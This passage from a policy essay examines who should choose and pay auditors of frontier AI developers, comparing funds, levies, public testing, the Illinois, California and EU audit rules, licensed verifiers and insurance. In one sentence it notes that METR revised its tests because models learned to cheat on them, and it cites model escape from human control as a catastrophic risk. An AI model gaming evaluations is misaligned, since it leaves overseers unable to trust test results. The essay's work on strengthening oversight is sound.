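The Gujarat reforms worked partly because the plants neither chose nor directly paid their auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement for AI. Leading companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. At mid-2025 spending levels, they estimate that each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. A $10 million contribution would cover 16 basic audits at $600,000 each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money.

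Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund. That would be quick, but a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent this, though someone with legal authority would have to impose it. Brundage and colleagues mention that assessors could instead be paid by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, both of which lose money if a report is too favourable. But each business would benefit from an audit that others had paid for, so too few might volunteer. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these alternatives because the evidence is so thin, although they wanted progress away from payment by the audited firm by the end of 2026.

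A government could also appoint assessors or do the work itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audits in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They describe auditors chosen by the audited firm as "lenient for re-selection", and say that those appointed by a public authority have a reason to do good work, to win the next contract. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could do black-box tests and audits of governance and security, under public supervision.

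Their comparison shows who audits each industry, but not which arrangement catches the most problems, so it supports public auditors less strongly than the Gujarat experiment supports random assignment. Public auditing is also expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | What happens to p | Main drawback |
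|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, as at METR | Usually the developer | No fee to lose, but access still at risk | Depends on donors |
| Voluntary common fund | The fund | Falls for fees; access still at risk unless members must admit the fund's choice | Companies can leave |
| Compulsory levy | An industry body, regulator or independent organisation | As for the fund, but companies can't stop paying | Needs legal authority |
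| Public appointment of a private assessor | A public authority | Falls if the developer can't refuse the appointment | Slow, inflexible hiring |
| Testing by a public body | The government | Falls if the law guarantees access | Large staff; slow to adapt |

Changing who pays assessors is easier than changing which assessors a developer admits. A developer could contribute to a fund and still admit only assessors it likes, so anyone who wanted to come back would still have a strong reason to please it. The fund's members would therefore need to agree in advance to admit any assessor the fund chose, with penalties for refusing.

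Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could take the same standard measurements. METR and SecureBio are not interchangeable, and a draw between the only two groups qualified to test a particular danger would offer little protection. An assessor may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that complex audits, such as those of company accounts, may call for assignments of more than a year. A fund could randomly choose among several qualified teams in each field and keep the chosen team in place for two or three years.

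Brundage and colleagues want separate funding for people who check the quality of audits, and a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that could bar bad auditors. A second team could check an audit by rerunning a sample of its tests on the same version of the model, provided the developer had kept that version and allowed access to it. For a judgement such as "the risk is low", a second reviewer could read the same confidential evidence and say whether they agreed.

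The cost looks manageable. In Gujarat, the researchers tentatively estimated that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Brundage and colleagues estimate that repeating one in five basic AI audits in full would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of each audit. Finding reviewers would be harder, because the people best able to check a biology or cyberattack evaluation are mostly busy carrying out their own and may be hoping for access to the same developer.

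## Audit duties in Illinois, California and the European Union

AI developers have so far let outside assessors in voluntarily. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest companies to hire an auditor every year. California has written rules for AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The European Union has a voluntary code and the legal power to examine models itself. Apart from that EU power, all these rules let developers choose their own assessors.

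### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and the rest of the law broadly follows those of California and New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes an audit duty on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

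The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety framework rules. A framework is the company's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including from models it uses only internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve mass-casualty weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from human control.

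The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A developer that promises to consider outside testing will therefore find its audit easier than one that promises to delay every release until outside testers have finished. Developers must publish any material change to their framework and a justification within 30 days, so they can't quietly weaken a promise. The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor also has grounds to compare the company's public statements with its internal records.

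The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", and Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic could be an early test of what the term means. The Act has no rule on how long an auditor may keep a client, how much of its income may come from that client, or whether its staff may take jobs there. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

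Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require them to read these materials on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act does not mention staff interviews or access to the models. Auditors could argue that they need both to judge whether internal controls work, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents. An audit based on documents alone would fall short of AAL-2, the level Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach soon.

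Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials who ask for more are entitled under the Act only to a version with permitted redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators expected officials to obtain some, though the Act doesn't explain how.

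A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework, makes a misleading statement or skips the audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every half hour, so for such a company the published report is likely to matter more than the fine.

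### California: rules for auditors only

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A later version, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to write audit standards. The version that the governor signed into law on September 9, 2026, contains neither the immunity nor the commission.

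The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization" (IVO). Before awarding this mark of quality, the agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical staff, can assess the risks of AI systems, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over misleading audit reports.

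No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary but also says the law establishes independent evaluations of AI. The law establishes a way to recognise evaluators, but developers decide whether any evaluations take place. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence, but they need not report what they found at any company.

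From January 1, 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers or carries out a "covered" AI audit to be registered with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That probably leaves out most red-teaming and capability tests, so METR could go on measuring time horizons without registering.

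Registration mainly requires an auditor to disclose its methods and qualifications, and the agency doesn't have to examine the auditor's competence first. The conduct rules are stricter than those in Illinois on several points. Auditors can't audit systems they helped to build. Nobody can work on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and nobody may seek or accept a job there while taking part. An earlier version would also have banned auditors from taking such a job for a year after the audit. Without that rule, they can apply as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following the standards of their own profession.

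AB 1405 also requires auditors to write down what they couldn't examine, including material gaps in their access. This rule is useful, but the report goes only to the audited company, and neither law requires the company to publish it. The public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. From 2029, a removed auditor would lose the right to do covered audits, so removal is a serious threat if the agency investigates often enough.

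### The European Union: a code and an inspection power

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses that risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois, and the Act has no revenue test. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

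That step comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Besides running their own tests, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, unless one of two exceptions applies.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that would raise the risk. This lets a developer release a smaller or cheaper variant without repeating the process. A more capable flagship shouldn't qualify, although the developer makes the comparison.

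The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This could happen often because there are so few evaluators. A developer that starts looking late, or offers terms that good evaluators refuse, might also rely on this exception, although the Code expects an early search.

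The Code's terms for evaluators are better than most described in earlier sections. It suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, which is more than any outsider had with o3. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's test inputs without permission. They also agree that, after release, some independent evaluators will get free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not delay publication of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. The "Supplier" clauses that OpenAI published in 2025 set no time limit for approval to publish.

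The developer gives any available reports from evaluators to the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluator, it has to explain which exception applied.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules and evaluate models itself. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. Of the arrangements described here, only this one removes the developer's control over both who evaluates the model and what access they get. But the Commission decides case by case whether to evaluate, so a developer may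 go for years without an evaluation.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment and a board committee to receive the results.

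The accord's clause on outside assessors, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who judges whether their controls "are operating as intended". The clause doesn't define "independent" or require the companies to show the report to anyone beyond their boards. It also lets them use an evaluator instead of an auditor, which is how OpenAI could present its four narrower assessments as fulfilling the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord states that "it may make sense" to put its steps into law later.

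The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go further. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. House members introduced the bill in July 2026, and it has not become law. If it passed, it could partly replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard that it considers at least substantially equivalent. The accord probably wouldn't qualify because it has no incident reporting and few details on audits.

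| | Illinois | California | EU Code of Practice | European Commission | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | Developers above the size limits | Only those that choose to be | Signatories' systemic-risk models | Any general-purpose model it decides to examine | The six signatories |
| How often | Every year | No set interval | For new models, with two exceptions | Case by case | Not stated |
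| Standard | The Act and the developer's own framework | State law, or the IVO's methods | The Code's rules for evaluations | The AI Act | The company's controls |
| Who chooses the assessor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Commission | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Normally the developer | Not fixed | Not the developer's choice | Not fixed |
| Access | Necessary materials | No guaranteed minimum | Adequate access to the model | Model and source code | Not stated |
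| Who sees the report | Public and officials, with redactions | The audited company | AI Office, subject to confidentiality | Commission | Board committee |
| After a bad report | State can sue over violations | No automatic step | Developer must address unacceptable risk | Restrictions, withdrawal or fines | Board sees to repairs |

### One broken promise under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy that outside biologists will finish testing every new model before customers can use it. In 2029 the developer releases a model nine days before the biologists finish. An auditor finds the dates in internal records and concludes that the developer ignored its policy.

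In Illinois, the auditor must describe any material deviation in her report, along with the company's explanation. The company reads the report first, and about a month later the attorney general and the public receive a redacted copy. Any redaction of the dates needs a stated justification. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation, and can't use it to have the model withdrawn. People harmed by the model keep any rights they have under other laws.

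If the developer redacts too much, the auditor can do little about it. The Act lets the developer bind the auditor to confidentiality, and its whistleblower protections cover the developer's own safety staff but don't mention outside auditors.

In California, a company may have no auditor to find the problem. If it has hired one for a covered audit, the auditor must report whether the company followed its internal safety policy, but only to the company itself. California's earlier frontier AI law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the attorney general can enforce civil penalties for violations, but he would first have to hear about the breach from an employee, a journalist or the company. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report the auditor's misconduct, but not if they report the client's. In a lawsuit over harm from the model, a court could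 treat the existence of an audit that followed state-recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

In the EU, an evaluator working under the Code would test the model, so she might discover that it gives dangerous answers without learning that the company had released it early. If her report did mention the early release, the AI Office would probably receive it, while the public might see only a summary. The Commission could then demand documents, examine the model, and ask the company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

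The public is therefore most likely to hear about the broken promise under Illinois law, while EU officials have the strongest powers to respond. An Illinois audit report could also prompt the Commission to act, because its officials can read what the company has to publish.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs want them to do more than certify quality. AI Frontiers traces the idea partly to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers would have to pay private regulators to oversee them. The government would set the safety outcomes, license organisations to work out how to reach them, and hold those organisations to account. Dean Ball, who supports a similar scheme, compares it with bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation and backed SB 813.

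They argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, could hire specialists faster than a government agency and would compete to develop better tests. The argument is strong on expertise. METR has changed its methods several times since 2023 because models learned to cheat or became too capable for its tasks, and a statute that required its 2023 tests would now be useless.

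AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, who could then win clients by being lenient. As in Gujarat, the threat of losing a licence does little unless somebody re-checks the work. SB 813 requires procedures for suspending a verifier, but it doesn't require the state to repeat a sample of each verifier's work.

Checking the results is also harder than the theory assumes. A government could measure how often a model gives out weapons instructions and drop a verifier whose clients do badly. But if the goal is to avoid a catastrophe, a lenient verifier and a strict one may have identical records for years. Clients can observe low prices and quick approval, so competition then rewards these more reliably than good judgement.

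It is also difficult to decide how much legal benefit certification should bring. A weak benefit may persuade few developers to take part, but a strong one makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The immunity in the first version of California's SB 813 would have made a lenient certificate very valuable. California dropped the immunity but not the bill, which AI Frontiers wrongly describes as having failed. This change reduced the incentive to shop for an easy certificate, but also the incentive to get one at all.

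Licensing would work better if a public body assigned the verifier and re-checked some of the verifier's conclusions. Illinois could do this by changing who selects the auditor and leaving most of its Act as it stands.

### Could insurers do the job?

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that judged a developer too generously would lose its own money when something went wrong. If no developer could operate without cover, an insurer could also demand access and refuse to insure a company that kept its monitoring records secret, whereas METR has no comparable power.

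Developers could still choose a lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear losses that a lenient auditor leaves to other people. This is an improvement on having developers pay their own auditors. The improvement would be smaller for very rare events, because an insurer's managers might collect years of bonuses from cheap policies before the first large claim. A regulator would also have to make sure that the insurer held enough capital to pay that claim.

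Insurers should be able to price harms that happen fairly often, such as the breaches during cyber tests in 2026. After enough breaches, an insurer could compare what they cost at companies with different containment rules and charge careless companies more. If the same weak controls also make a catastrophe more likely, the higher premiums would reduce both risks.

Catastrophes are much harder to price directly. For a policy that pays up to $10 billion, the expected claim is $1 million a year if the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, but $100 million if the chance is 1 in 100. Insurers have no record of past AI disasters to help them judge which estimate is closer. The same flaw could also affect several developers at once, and insurers depend on their customers not all claiming together. Insurers may therefore charge a very high premium, exclude the worst events or refuse cover.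 Many American insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress created a federal backstop the following year.

Even if the insurer priced the risk correctly, it would have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the insurer with the $10 billion limit expects to lose only $10 million. It has no financial reason to demand precautions that cost $50 million, even if they would remove the risk entirely. The developer has some reason to be careful because it might lose its whole business, but no company is worth enough to cover every possible loss. Governments have accepted a similar limit for nuclear power. In the United States, reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of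 a larger accident, up to a legal cap.

Insurance also depends on liability. If someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, the victims may be unable to prove which model that person used or how much it helped. The insurer would then owe nothing and would have had little reason to test for that danger beforehand.

An insurer also has no reason to publish its findings, and might prefer to keep a good method of judging risk from its competitors. If it found the nine-day gap, it might raise the developer's premium, and nobody outside the two companies would know why. Compulsory insurance could therefore supplement the Illinois audit but would be a poor replacement for it.
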